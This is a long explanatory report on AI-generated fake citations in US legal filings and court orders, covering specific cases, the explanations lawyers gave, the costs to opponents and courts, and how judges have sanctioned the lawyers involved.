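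Government lawyers have made the same mistake. Rudy Renfer, a federal prosecutor in North Carolina, was defending the Department of Defense in a civil lawsuit over military health coverage. The plaintiff, Derence Fivehouse, a licensed attorney representing himself, told the court that Renfer's brief contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented what cases had held. The magistrate judge wrote in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) that the court's review "showed that Fivehouse was right."

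Renfer was an experienced lawyer. Law360's *Prosecutor Resigns, Judge Shows Slide Deck On AI Errors* (2026) reports that he admitted in March to using AI to help draft the brief and called it "the worst decision I've ever made in my 30-year career". He left the prosecutor's office.

Two prosecutors in Nevada County, California, filed documents with serious citation errors in four criminal cases in August and September 2025, according to a declaration quoted in The Sacramento Bee's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors*. *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that three of the cases belonged to Madison Maxwell, including one that involved a petition to release a man from jail.

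The prosecution's answer to that petition, in the case of Kyle Kjoller, cited eight cases. Three did not exist, and three more were real but did not contain what the prosecution claimed, according to Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message*. The district attorney's office says an audit covering 18 months found no other errors caused by AI. In August 2026 an appeals court appointed a judge to investigate.

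When Pfefferkorn downloaded the database in October 2025, it listed no US prosecutors, although the Nevada County documents were already on file. The absence of prosecutors showed only that no court had yet written about such a case.

### How State Farm's lawyers came to file invented cases

Trust in a legal AI product can lead lawyers to skip checking citations, as happened in *Meni-Siliga v. A's Contractor, Inc.*, a dispute over a fire-damaged house near Los Angeles. The firm Musick, Peeler & Garrett represented the insurer State Farm. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658* (2026) reports that Jacquelene Robinson, one of the firm's attorneys, used Irys, an AI tool made for lawyers, and failed to verify some of the citations. The resulting motions cited cases that do not exist and contained fabricated quotations.

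The homeowner's lawyers discovered the errors, and the story became public in August 2026. The firm apologized and filed corrected versions. A judge later imposed a $999.99 sanction, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

State Farm's outside counsel had believed that the tool was connected to Westlaw and that it checked citations itself. A tool can have one of these features without the other. A database connection helps the model while it writes, but checking means comparing every citation in the finished draft with the actual opinion.

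Even if counsel had been right about Westlaw, someone would still have needed to check the draft. The lawyer in *United States v. Farris* had used a product from Westlaw's publisher, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers."

People who believe that software has already checked a document also see no reason to check it themselves. A single Westlaw search for any of the invented cases would have shown that the tool had not checked that case.

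Checking only some citations can easily miss false ones. If a motion has 20 citations, three of them false, and a lawyer looks up ten at random, the chance of finding all three is only about 10%. The chance of finding at least one is about 90%, so a partial check can alert the lawyer to the problem, but it is enough only if the lawyer then checks all the other citations.

### What lawyers say went wrong

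Lawyers usually explain themselves after a judge orders them to say why they should not be sanctioned, so they have a strong incentive to give the least damaging account. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, published in September 2025, collected these explanations from court records around the country and found that lawyers most often blamed their assistants.

At least seven of the lawyers quoted said that someone else had written the draft or supplied the citations. A Florida lawyer handling an appeal for free had hired a freelance paralegal, and one in Texas blamed a law clerk. Delegation plausibly explains how AI text got into a brief without the signer's knowledge, but not why the signer failed to look up the cases, as Rule 11 requires. The Florida lawyer admitted that he "did not review the authority cited" before filing.

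Deadlines are another common explanation. An Indiana lawyer said he had three days to file his brief. The court record usually shows how much time a lawyer had, so this claim is easier to verify than most. But checking whether a case exists takes a few minutes at most, and a lawyer without time for that could ask for an extension or cite fewer cases. Time pressure is a better excuse for missing a misrepresented holding, since finding one requires reading the opinion.

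Renfer at first said that he had accidentally filed an unfinished draft. The judge did not accept this and found that Renfer had made false or misleading statements about where the errors came from, FindLaw reports. Even if true, Renfer's explanation would account only for why a bad draft reached the court, not for how invented quotations got into it.

Many lawyers say they did not know that AI could invent cases. Schwartz could say so with some credibility in early 2023, but the claim has become harder to believe, particularly since the American Bar Association published a formal opinion on generative AI in July 2024. It also fits poorly with blaming a deadline, because a lawyer who saw no danger in the citations would probably not have checked them even with another week.

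More plausibly, some lawyers know that a chatbot can invent a case when it writes a brief but don't expect it to do so when it edits one. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, discusses a lawyer who acknowledged that the profession had widely discussed the risks of AI but had not connected them with what he thought of as editing. The blog calls his account plausible because hallucinations can appear in either kind of work. A model that revises a paragraph generates new text, so it can change a quotation or add a case. The blog advises finishing any AI editing before the last citation check.

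Maxwell, the Nevada County prosecutor, gave a similar explanation in a sworn declaration. According to CalMatters, which published Johnson's report, Maxwell had used AI to edit documents without knowing that it could insert nonexistent cases. The prosecutor job was her first after law school. She also said that her supervisor had encouraged prosecutors to use AI without giving them a policy or training, and that diabetes had affected her concentration.

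District Attorney Jesse Wilson, whose office formerly employed Maxwell, supported part of this account when he conceded that the office "was not fully prepared" for the risks of generative AI. The editing explanation is harder to accept for the Kjoller document, where six of eight cases were invented or misrepresented. If the original citations were sound, the edit must have been more like a rewrite. Maxwell said she could not be certain which errors came from AI, from her own drafting or from her illness.

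The explanations for that document have also changed. According to Jenner & Block, the prosecutor first told the defence by phone that she had been "going too fast in her research", and a later brief called the mistakes "scrivener's errors" (slips in writing or copying). Neither explanation mentioned AI. The office first acknowledged in February 2026 that the mistakes had "all the markings" of AI errors.

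A lawyer's claim to have relied on a tool is hard to verify without a record of what the lawyer typed and what the software returned. A Louisiana lawyer told a court that she had mistakenly relied on an AI-assisted Westlaw product to verify the citations. She could not produce the research history because the colleague who had generated the citations was by then suspended from practice, so the court had no way to test her explanation, which may well be true.

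Lawyers' admission that they did not check every citation is the most credible thing they say in these cases, because it counts against them. It also accompanies nearly every other explanation. The record supports delegation, haste and misplaced trust as reasons for skipping the check, but gives little support to accidents such as filing the wrong draft.

### How little anyone knows about the tools

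In June 2026, AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* reported that people who submitted hallucinated content had most often used chatbots. That may be true, but it can't be confirmed from the database, because four out of five entries for lawyers don't name the tool.

| Tool recorded | Entries involving a lawyer | Share of 587 |
|---|---|---|
| "Implied" | 321 | 55% |
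| "Unidentified" | 145 | 25% |
| At least one named tool | 117 | 20% |

About 57 of the 117 entries with a named tool mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 mention Claude, 6 Copilot, 5 Gemini and 3 Perplexity. Between 30 and 40 name a product sold to lawyers. Pfefferkorn found a similar pattern a year earlier. Of the 34 cases with a named tool, 18 involved some version of ChatGPT, and Westlaw's AI tools came second with six.

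Because of missing data, ChatGPT's share of the lawyers' cases could be anywhere from about 10%, if none of the 466 "Implied" and "Unidentified" entries involved it, to 89%, if all of them did. The cases where the tool is known may not be typical either. A lawyer who used a respected legal product has a reason to tell the judge, because relying on it sounds more reasonable than relying on a free chatbot.

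Even with complete data, we could not rank the tools by error rate without knowing how much lawyers use each one. Suppose 2% of 8,000 filings drafted with tool A contain a false citation, as do 4% of 2,000 filings drafted with tool B. Tool A would account for 160 bad filings and tool B for 80, although B's error rate is twice as high.

Among the cases that name the AI tool, ChatGPT appears in about four times as many as Claude. If lawyers used ChatGPT for more than four times as many filings, and courts were equally likely to catch the errors and name the tool in both cases, ChatGPT would have the lower error rate. Nobody has published the usage figures needed to compare the two rates.

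## What harm do false citations do to opponents, courts and rulings?

False citations take up opponents' and judges' time, and in at least five American cases judges have included false authority in their own orders. Looking up the citations usually takes less time than dealing with the filer afterwards, and undoing a ruling can take a year or longer.

A chatbot can write a page of false citations in seconds, but checking them takes longer because databases are incomplete and one failed search doesn't prove that a case is invented. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce appeal, a lawyer cited *Johnson v. Johnson*, supposedly a 2009 decision of the state's supreme court. The judges searched for it by name, reporter citation and claimed holding, and found nothing (Watkins, 2025).

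### The Arnold & Porter bill

The fee order in *Zheng v. ICANN* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, records in unusual detail what one opponent spent. The law firm Arnold & Porter was defending Verisign, an internet domain registry, against a man who represented himself and wanted to register one- and two-character domain names. In two filings a week apart, he cited dozens of cases that the judge could not find, including some he attributed to the judge's own court. He expressed some regret, then cited more invented cases when he opposed the fee request.

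The judge reduced the firm's bill in three steps.

| Step | Hours | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Verisign's request | 184.2 | $212,704 |
| Lower hourly rates | 184.2 | $176,345 |
| Hours cut by 25% | 138.15 | $132,259 |
| Halved because the plaintiff had no lawyer | – | $66,129 |

Very little of this was the cost of looking up cases. The firm spent 108.3 of its 184.2 hours on the fee request itself and 52.2 on answering a motion to reconsider the dismissal. The judge identified at least one apparently AI-generated citation in that motion. The remaining hours, about 24, went to three other filings. Two answered the plaintiff's repeated argument that he had properly served Verisign with the lawsuit, and the third asked for a conference about several problems, including his use of AI.

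If a lawyer needs five minutes to rule out each invented case, 36 cases take three hours, or $2,700 at the lowest hourly rate the judge allowed. The $212,704 is therefore better evidence of what it costs to fight a persistent litigant who also uses fake citations, and to ask a court for the money back, than of what the citations alone cost.

Verisign must itself pay more than two thirds of the bill it submitted, including half of the amount the judge considered reasonable. The judge thought the plaintiff very likely could not afford a six-figure award. Bloomberg Government reports that the plaintiff then appealed with a 456-page opening brief, made up mostly of his old motions. The judge had already faulted at least two of those motions for hallucinated citations, so the same false citations went to a second court.

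Lawyers who defend companies say AI has made pro se litigation more expensive. Minh Vu of Seyfarth Shaw described getting replies to her team's filings within an hour. Kristin White, a partner at the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, told Bloomberg Government that such cases cost about 10% to 15% more to defend than a typical employment claim. She attributes the extra cost to larger settlement demands, more motions and bigger fights over evidence, all of which can happen without false citations. She only suspects that most of these litigants used AI.

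When a lawyer is responsible, the opponent may recover more. An Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations, Bloomberg Government reports. Collecting the money can take a lot of work. In New York, a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his fake citations, after he gave them what the judge called the "runaround", according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

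### Judges' time

Judges also have to decide what to do about the person who filed the false citations. In April 2025 Lee Dunst, a federal magistrate judge in New York, found that five cases cited in a plaintiff's motion did not exist. He wrote that he had to survey the case law on lawyers' misuse of AI instead of "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure", Bloomberg Government reports.

Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Laredo, Texas, made a similar complaint that July about a brief in which the only real case was one the opposing lawyer had supplied. Her court is one of the busiest in the country, and she wrote that it had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations", let alone reading the growing case law about them.

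These accounts are credible, but they don't provide a national estimate of the harm. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which supports the federal judiciary, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it knew of such incidents "anecdotally" and did not systematically track judges' responses to them. Every hour a court spends on false citations also takes time from other cases, and a litigant who waits a few weeks longer for a ruling is unlikely to learn why.

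### How two invented cases decided a divorce dispute

The harm is greater when a judge relies on a false citation. *Shahid v. Esaam* shows how this can happen without the judge using AI. A husband in Georgia filed for divorce in April 2022 and served his wife by publication, meaning he published a notice instead of having the papers delivered to her. The court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023 the wife, who had moved to Texas, asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not made a reasonable effort to find her before publishing the notice.

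The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, opposed the request in a filing that cited two fictitious cases, among other bogus authorities. After a hearing, the trial judge refused to reopen the divorce. Lynch appears to have drafted the judge's order, which relied on the same two cases.

Judges in many state courts commonly have lawyers prepare orders, as The Volokh Conspiracy noted in *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025). This saves an overworked judge time, but a false citation can go from one side's brief into a binding order without anyone on the court's staff having written it. The only check is then the judge's review before signing, and a judge who has just agreed with one side has little reason to doubt that side's draft.

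The wife had no automatic right to appeal, so she had to ask the Georgia Court of Appeals to take the case. The court agreed, and she pointed out that the two cases did not exist. Lynch did not respond to the point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 case citations were either invented or irrelevant. Lynch also asked for her fees on appeal and supported the request with another invented case, *Johnson v. Johnson*. Georgia law does not allow such fees under the statute she cited.

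The wife had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without one, a Georgia appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that the wife had overcome this presumption by showing that both cases cited in the order were fictitious. On 30 June 2025 the court vacated (cancelled) the order and imposed a $2,500 penalty on Lynch. It also told the trial court to hold a new hearing on the wife's petition, which still had no valid ruling after twenty months.

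The appeals judges suspected AI but made no finding about who or what had put the cases into the order, and the source made no difference to the wife.

### A prosecutor's draft in a murder case

The same thing happened a few months later in a Georgia murder case. Hannah Payne, who is serving life plus 13 years for killing Kenneth Herring, had asked for a new trial. Assistant district attorney Deborah Leslie used AI to draft the state's opposition and a proposed order denying the request. In September 2025, the trial judge adopted much of the proposed order, including citations to cases that don't exist or don't support the points they were cited for.

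In *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026), the Georgia Supreme Court listed nine such citations from the order. When the justices asked Leslie at oral argument whether they had been in her draft, she said she did not believe so and that someone had revised it. Nine days later, she admitted in an affidavit that she had used AI without verifying the cases. She identified twelve more bad citations in her trial court briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her Supreme Court brief.

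Land wrote that the court had been "sidetracked from our obligation of resolving the merits of Payne's appeal". On 5 May 2026 the justices vacated the order, barred Leslie from practising before them for six months and told the trial court to write a new order without help from either side's lawyers. They did not decide whether Payne deserves a new trial. Eight months after the first ruling, Payne and Herring's family were again waiting for the trial court to rule.

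The justices also urged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully because a lawyer may have used AI to write them. A trial judge in neighbouring Fulton County has since required filers to certify the citations in proposed orders as well as in briefs (Emadi, *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations*, 2026).

An appeal does not always undo such an order. Reason's *AI in Court* summarizes a California case in which one side's lawyer introduced nonexistent cases, and neither side's lawyer nor the judge noticed. The opposing lawyer then submitted a proposed order that cited them, and the trial court adopted it. The appeals court upheld the order because the opposing lawyer had forfeited the client's right to complain by submitting it.

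### Two federal judges

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges issued rulings containing false material that came from their own staff. One was Julien Neals of New Jersey, who issued an opinion on 30 June in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers sent him a list of errors. Senator Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, summarized the list in a letter to Neals (Grassley, 2025). The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that they had not made, quoted words that do not appear in the cited decisions, and said that courts had refused to dismiss cases they had in fact dismissed.

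Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of both his chambers and the law school. He said someone had then docketed an early draft by mistake, before the usual review. Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the lawyers' letter and issued a new one on 19 August. Grassley complained that the new opinion did not mention the old one. Neals pointed to a footnote that does, but it refers only to a "preliminary draft opinion" and omits both the errors and the use of AI.

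By then the false material had spread to another case. The legal news site Above the Law reported that shareholders suing a different company, Outlook Therapeutics, had cited the withdrawn opinion. Even a non-binding decision carries more weight than a lawyer's brief, and a reader who finds a real opinion has little reason to check every quotation in it.

On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and universities. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, quoted phrases that are not in the law and relied on declarations by four people who do not appear in the record, according to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. The state pointed out the errors two days later, and Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version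 that carried the original date.

Wingate (2025) blamed a law clerk's use of the AI tool Perplexity and, like Neals, an early draft that had not gone through review. The two judges wrote to the same official a day apart, and both letters contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." Both explanations may be true, but the shared wording makes the letters less convincing as independent accounts.

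Wingate's explanation that the problem was a wrong draft also does not account for the corrected order, which still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a federal appeals decision that does not exist. Mississippi Today had publicly questioned that citation in July 2025, as Robinson (2026) reported in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*. Either nobody checked the replacement properly, or the check missed an invented case even though everyone involved knew there was a problem. In his letter that October, Wingate described new safeguards, such as printing every cited case from Westlaw, but did not mention *Cousins*.

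On 22 October 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit vacated the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had issued after the temporary order, and gave the case to another judge. Its reasons included the fabrications and what it saw as his misreading of Supreme Court precedent. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Arrington notes that Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues. The teachers and students who had won the injunction lost its protection, although by Wingate's account the false material in the first order came from his own clerk.

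Both judges removed their faulty rulings from the public docket so that nobody would rely on them. That aim is sensible, but removing the rulings also hides evidence of the errors. The Fifth Circuit could examine Wingate's original order only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion, and the appeals judges called themselves "lucky" to have it.

### How many such rulings there are

The Washington Times (2025) reported that in August 2025, four of the nearly 250 cases in the Charlotin database, or less than 2%, involved judicial rulings. These were the Neals and Wingate orders, the Georgia divorce case and one from India. The percentage can't be generalized to all court rulings, because the database mostly contains cases in which a court caught the error in time.

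Circumstances also helped bring the known examples to light. An opponent noticed the errors in the Georgia divorce and in both federal cases, and in *Payne* the justices of a state supreme court asked about the citations. If the wife in the Georgia divorce had not been able to afford an appeal, or the appeals court had refused her application, she would have been left with an order based on two invented cases.

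John Browning, a retired Texas appeals judge, said it was "frighteningly likely" that more trial judges would adopt bogus citations from lawyers' drafts (Belanger, 2025, *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*). Peter Henderson, a Princeton researcher who studies citation errors, doubted that this was happening every day, because opponents usually catch fake cases. But he thought it might happen more often in courts with heavy caseloads and less active opponents. *Payne* has since confirmed Browning's prediction that it would happen again, but does not show how common it is.

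Some court orders with false citations may have gone unnoticed, so the total is unknown. If people discover a share d of them, the total is the known number divided by d. Five known American orders would mean ten in all if d is 50%, and a hundred if it is 5%. Estimating d would require a random check of orders that nobody has challenged, like the one for briefs.

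## How do courts respond, and do penalties deter?

US courts have mostly handled hallucinated content under rules that predate chatbots. Judges' responses can range from a warning to dismissal of the lawsuit, and much depends on how the filer behaves once someone notices the problem. Penalties became heavier as cases increased, but it is hard to tell whether they have made anyone check more carefully.

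### The powers that courts use

In federal trial courts, judges usually start with Rule 11. They can also draw on several other powers.

| Source of power | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 | Fines, payment of the opponent's fees, compulsory training, dismissal | The penalty may go no further than deterrence requires |
| Inherent authority | Similar penalties for any abuse of the court's process | The judge ordinarily has to find bad faith |
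| A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1927 | Payment of the opponent's extra costs and fees | Applies only to a lawyer who "multiplies the proceedings" |
| Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 46 | Fines, suspension or disbarment by an appeals court | The lawyer must get notice and a chance to respond |
| A court's local rules | Removal of out-of-state lawyers, penalties for their local partners | Rules differ from court to court |
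| Referral to a state bar | Suspension or loss of the licence to practise | The bar decides in a separate proceeding |

Courts differ on whether a judge must find subjective bad faith before imposing Rule 11 sanctions that no opponent has requested. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* had to make that finding. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi also acted on its own initiative, but it applied an objective standard and fined two lawyers it considered careless rather than dishonest.

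Bad faith has also become easier to establish. In *Mata*, the court based its finding of bad faith on evidence that the lawyers had avoided finding out the truth. The Mississippi court wrote that relying on AI output without verifying it is enough to support such a finding. One of the lawyers said she had not known what a hallucinated case was, but the court did not believe her. It cited *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), in which the Fifth Circuit appeals court said that ignorance of the risks is no longer an excuse.

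State bars act more slowly than courts, but they can stop a lawyer from practicing. In November 2023, Colorado's disciplinary judge approved a suspension of a year and a day for Zachariah Crabill, who had first blamed an intern for his false citations. He had to serve 90 days, according to Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026). California's State Bar has charged three lawyers, according to Daily Journal's *State Bar charges 3 attorneys over AI-generated fake citations*. The bar accuses one of citing a nonexistent case in a trademark dispute and falsely certifying that he had verified it.

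### From an order to show cause to a sanction

A judge who suspects hallucinated content usually issues an order to show cause, which tells the filer to explain why the court should not impose sanctions. In *Withers*, Judge Aycock (2025) ordered the lawyers on 10 December to bring two copies of the cases she could not find and to be ready to discuss every authority in their filings. Both sides then admitted that the citations came from unverified AI use and asked to file corrected briefs. The hearing took place on 20 January 2026, and the sanctions followed on 8 June.

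Some judges look for more false citations before they act. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight problems with the authorities in a motion to dismiss and began drafting an order to show cause. It then waited to see whether the other side would also use false citations. The other side did not, but it flagged only one of the false quotations in the motion.

Litigants who respond badly when a court questions fabricated citations can lose the rest of their case. In the Oregon Supreme Court's *Witkins v. McGreevy* (2026), the petitioners admitted that their filings contained fabricated authorities and blamed a service called LegalAI. The court struck the petition and their response to its order, then dismissed the proceeding. It struck parts of two cases that day, the first time it had dealt with the problem, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses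 petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

An order to show cause can also end without any sanction. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, a 2025 Oregon case, a law firm included two fake AI-generated citations in a brief. The firm promptly acknowledged them and took its own corrective steps, which satisfied the court, according to the Washington State Bar Association's *Parade of Horribles* (2026).

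### People without a lawyer

Pro se litigants are subject to Rule 11, but a judge may consider whether a filer has legal training and can afford to pay. Skadden's *Robo-Counsel* (2025) describes *An v. Archblock*, an April 2025 Delaware case in which a plaintiff who prepared his own motions used quotations that the court could not find in any case on Westlaw. Vice Chancellor Lori Will denied his motion and threatened sanctions but did not impose them. She ordered him to attach a sworn statement to any future filing he prepared with AI, according to Law360's *Vice Chancellor Warns Plaintiff Over AI-Generated Filings* (2025).

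The plaintiff in *Zheng v. ICANN* fared much worse and owes $66,129 of his opponent's fees, even after the judge halved the amount because the plaintiff had no lawyer. In *Ferris v. Amazon.com Services*, which Elrod cites, a Mississippi court took a more measured approach and made a self-represented plaintiff pay only the costs Amazon had incurred in responding to fabricated citations.

Under Rule 11, a court can order pro se litigants, who represent themselves, to pay for unsupported legal arguments, but it cannot order a client with a lawyer to do so, because those arguments are the lawyer's responsibility.

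### Four decisions on lawyers

Four decisions issued between December 2025 and June 2026 show what affects the penalties lawyers receive: *Fletcher*, *Withers*, the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* and the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026).

| Decision | False content | Lawyers' response | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette* | 15 invented cases, 8 false quotations | Amended briefs that kept the unsupported statements | $110,204 from two lawyers, clients' claims dismissed |
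| *Fletcher* | 16 false quotations, 5 other misstatements | Blamed public case databases, admitted AI use only when asked | $2,500 |
| *LNU* | 2 invented cases, several false quotations and misdescribed cases | Called the invented cases typing errors, denied AI use | $2,500 each from two lawyers, six-month suspensions |
| *Withers* | 6 invented cases, from both sides | Admitted AI use and apologized | $1,000 to $3,500 each from four lawyers, two-year bans for two of them |

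The amount of false content does not explain these differences. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio*, the Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) set standard fines of $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. In *Fletcher*, 15 of the 16 false quotations were attributed to court decisions. Under Oregon's standard, the fine for those 15 alone would have been $15,000, six times the actual fine.

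### Why candour matters

Heather Hersh, the lawyer in *Fletcher*, made her position worse by trying to explain it. When the Fifth Circuit asked how she had verified her brief, she said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". When asked for details, she named sources including Google Scholar, CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw. The judges checked the case summaries on these sites and could not find the quotations. She also named Casetext and vLex, which are AI products.

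Hersh acknowledged using AI only after the court asked her directly, and said she had used it just to organize her arguments and shorten paragraphs. The court concluded that AI had drafted most or all of the brief and that she had not checked it. Elrod wrote that the court would probably have been more lenient if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more open.

The lawyers in *LNU*, an asylum case, were Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds. Sethi's brief cited "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", neither of which exists. He told the court these were "typographical errors" for *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Those cases are real, but they have different volume and page numbers and did not support his points. At oral argument, Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI. A few minutes later he conceded that AI use was "possible", and then that an unlicensed law graduate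 had drafted the brief. No licensed lawyer had read the cases. The court also found "Eduardo v. Garland" in a brief that Sethi had filed for another client.

The Ninth Circuit imposed the suspensions because of the denials. It did not punish the use of AI itself, because in its view lawyers break the rules "at the point of signing and filing", whatever tool they used to draft. The court said that a lawyer who discovers a hallucinated citation should immediately tell the court and the opponent, describe the error, and disclose where it came from or admit to not knowing. Even if Rounds was not certain that the drafter had used AI, he could not have known that the drafter hadn't.

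Both groups of clients had won by then. The Fifth Circuit had overturned the order Hersh was appealing, and the Ninth Circuit had granted the asylum seekers' petition. The penalties were for the lawyers' conduct, separate from the merits of the cases.

Candour does not guarantee a small fine. A U.S. Bankruptcy Court credited the Semrad law firm and one of its lawyers for remorse and candour but still ordered them to pay a total of $5,500, more than twice Hersh's fine. A Connecticut lawyer who showed remorse paid $500 (Sawicki, 2025, *Conn. Atty Fined $500 For AI-Generated Errors In Wage Suit*). These cases differ in too many ways to show how much candour affects a fine. It is still reasonable to believe judges who say it affected their decision, particularly as lying to a court is itself an offence.

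### Corrections that leave the error in place

A corrected brief can be almost as misleading as the original. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case, opponents pointed out in January 2026 that a brief by a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, a well-known corporate firm, contained fictitious citations and fabricated quotations. The next day he acknowledged that someone had used AI to revise the text, blamed a paralegal's review and filed a corrected version. Will (2026) explained that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the law.

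For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for a principle about the financial interests of fiduciaries (people who manage something on others' behalf). The opinion doesn't mention that principle. Removing the quotation marks made the error harder to detect, because a reader could have searched the opinion for a quotation, but the sentence now looks like an ordinary paraphrase.

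The lawyer also complained that his opponents should have discussed the errors with him before telling the judge. Will replied that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer gives a court false citations. On 1 July 2026 she ordered him and his firm to explain themselves under oath. She included the firm because Delaware's Rule 11 makes law firms jointly responsible for their lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances.

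In *Couvrette*, the plaintiffs' lawyers similarly deleted the invented cases but left the statements of law those cases were supposed to support, without citations. In one place they removed only the quotation marks. The judge wrote, "Rather than a correction, Mr. Brigandi attempted a coverup."

Sethi corrected the brief he had filed for another client by listing two citations as "errors" and giving replacements. The Ninth Circuit found this inadequate because he had not told the court that the original cases never existed. The appellant in *Williams v. Honl USA* (2026) likewise asked to file an amended brief that "corrects the legal standard and citations" without saying what had gone wrong.

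### How the Oregon total reached $110,000

*Couvrette* began as a family dispute over a winery. Stephen Brigandi, a California lawyer, represented the plaintiffs for free. Because he was from out of state, an Oregon lawyer also had to take part, and Timothy Murphy filled that role as local counsel. The defendants pointed out the first two invented cases in April 2025, but the plaintiffs' next brief, filed in May, cited six more.

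The penalty came in two orders, which Vaquill AI breaks down as follows.

| Part | Brigandi | Murphy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine: 15 cases at $500, 8 quotations at $1,000 | $15,500.00 | – | $15,500.00 |
| Opponents' fees, split 85% to 15% | $80,498.72 | $14,205.66 | $94,704.38 |
| Total | $95,998.72 | $14,205.66 | $110,204.38 |

This is why reports of the case differ. The ABA Journal rounds the total to $110,000. OPB describes that amount as a fine on one lawyer, but 86% of it was legal fees and two lawyers shared it. Michigan Public reported $109,700, which equals the fees plus $15,000, so its figure probably leaves out $500 of the fine.

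The judge explained why he went beyond the state court's list of fines. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living," he wrote, and a lawyer who knows the fine for a fake case might decide that skipping the research is worth it. The state court has sometimes imposed less than its list requires. In March 2026, it reduced another lawyer's fine from at least $16,500 to $10,000. The judge in that case noted the lawyer's serious health problems, according to ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*. Vaquill AI adds that the lawyer had explained the errors in detail and had responded before the list existed.

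The clients in *Couvrette* suffered the most serious consequence, as the judge permanently dismissed their claims. He could not fine them, but he found that one of them had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself. Brigandi had not paid his $15,500 fine by 12 June 2026, and the court ordered him to show why it should not hold him in contempt. In July he asked the court to drop the sanctions and said he had never used AI.

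### When both sides are at fault

In *Withers*, a lawyer sued the City of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over legal fees. His side cited two invented cases, and the city's side cited four. All four lawyers admitted what had happened and apologized, but the penalties were still heavy.

The two out-of-state lawyers who had drafted the briefs lost their permission to appear in the case. The court barred them from its cases for two years and fined Kathleen Wilson, who represented the plaintiff, $2,500 and Kathryn Williams, who represented the city, $3,500. Several of Wilson's filings contained false material, and she left most of the work of correcting them to her local counsel. Williams had ignored her firm's policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output and had used research software that, by her first account, was not designed to cover Mississippi.

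Williams argued that her statements of law were correct even though the cases she cited were fake. The court gave her no credit for this and quoted an Alabama judge who had called getting the law right this way a "stroke of pure luck". Giving credit would encourage lawyers who feel sure of the law to let a chatbot supply the citations.

The two local lawyers had not used AI or known that their partners were using it. But each had to pay $1,000 and leave the case because their names were on the briefs and they had not checked the citations. In *Couvrette*, Murphy was liable even though he had not signed the briefs. Supervisors can also be liable. In April 2026 a federal judge sanctioned a lawyer in Fresno mainly for failing to oversee a colleague, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026).

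The clients in *Withers* suffered too. The court cancelled a trial set for March 2026, and the June order left both sides without lawyers. The plaintiff had until 7 August to find a new lawyer or say he would represent himself; otherwise, the court would dismiss his case.

### How large penalties usually are

None of these four decisions is typical. Vaquill AI's *AI hallucination sanctions tracker* (2026) lists 19 American matters with amounts from $2,000 to the $110,204 in *Couvrette*, but it is a selection of notable orders. Vaquill's count of the 587 entries involving lawyers in the Charlotin database is more representative. Of these, 158 (27%) include a monetary penalty, with a median of $3,000, and 116 (20%) include a professional sanction.

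The database records a monetary penalty or a professional sanction in at most 274 of the lawyers' cases, or 47%, and in fewer if some entries have both. The other lawyers may still have received a public reprimand from the judge or lost a motion, and a bar may have disciplined some of them later.

### Rules meant to prevent false citations

Some judges require parties to disclose AI use as a precaution. In March 2025, a Delaware judge ordered both sides in a lawsuit to certify whether they used generative AI in any future filing, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Other orders apply only to people whose filings have already caused problems. For two years, every lawyer at Sethi's firm must state under penalty of perjury whether AI was used in a filing and, if so, name the tool.

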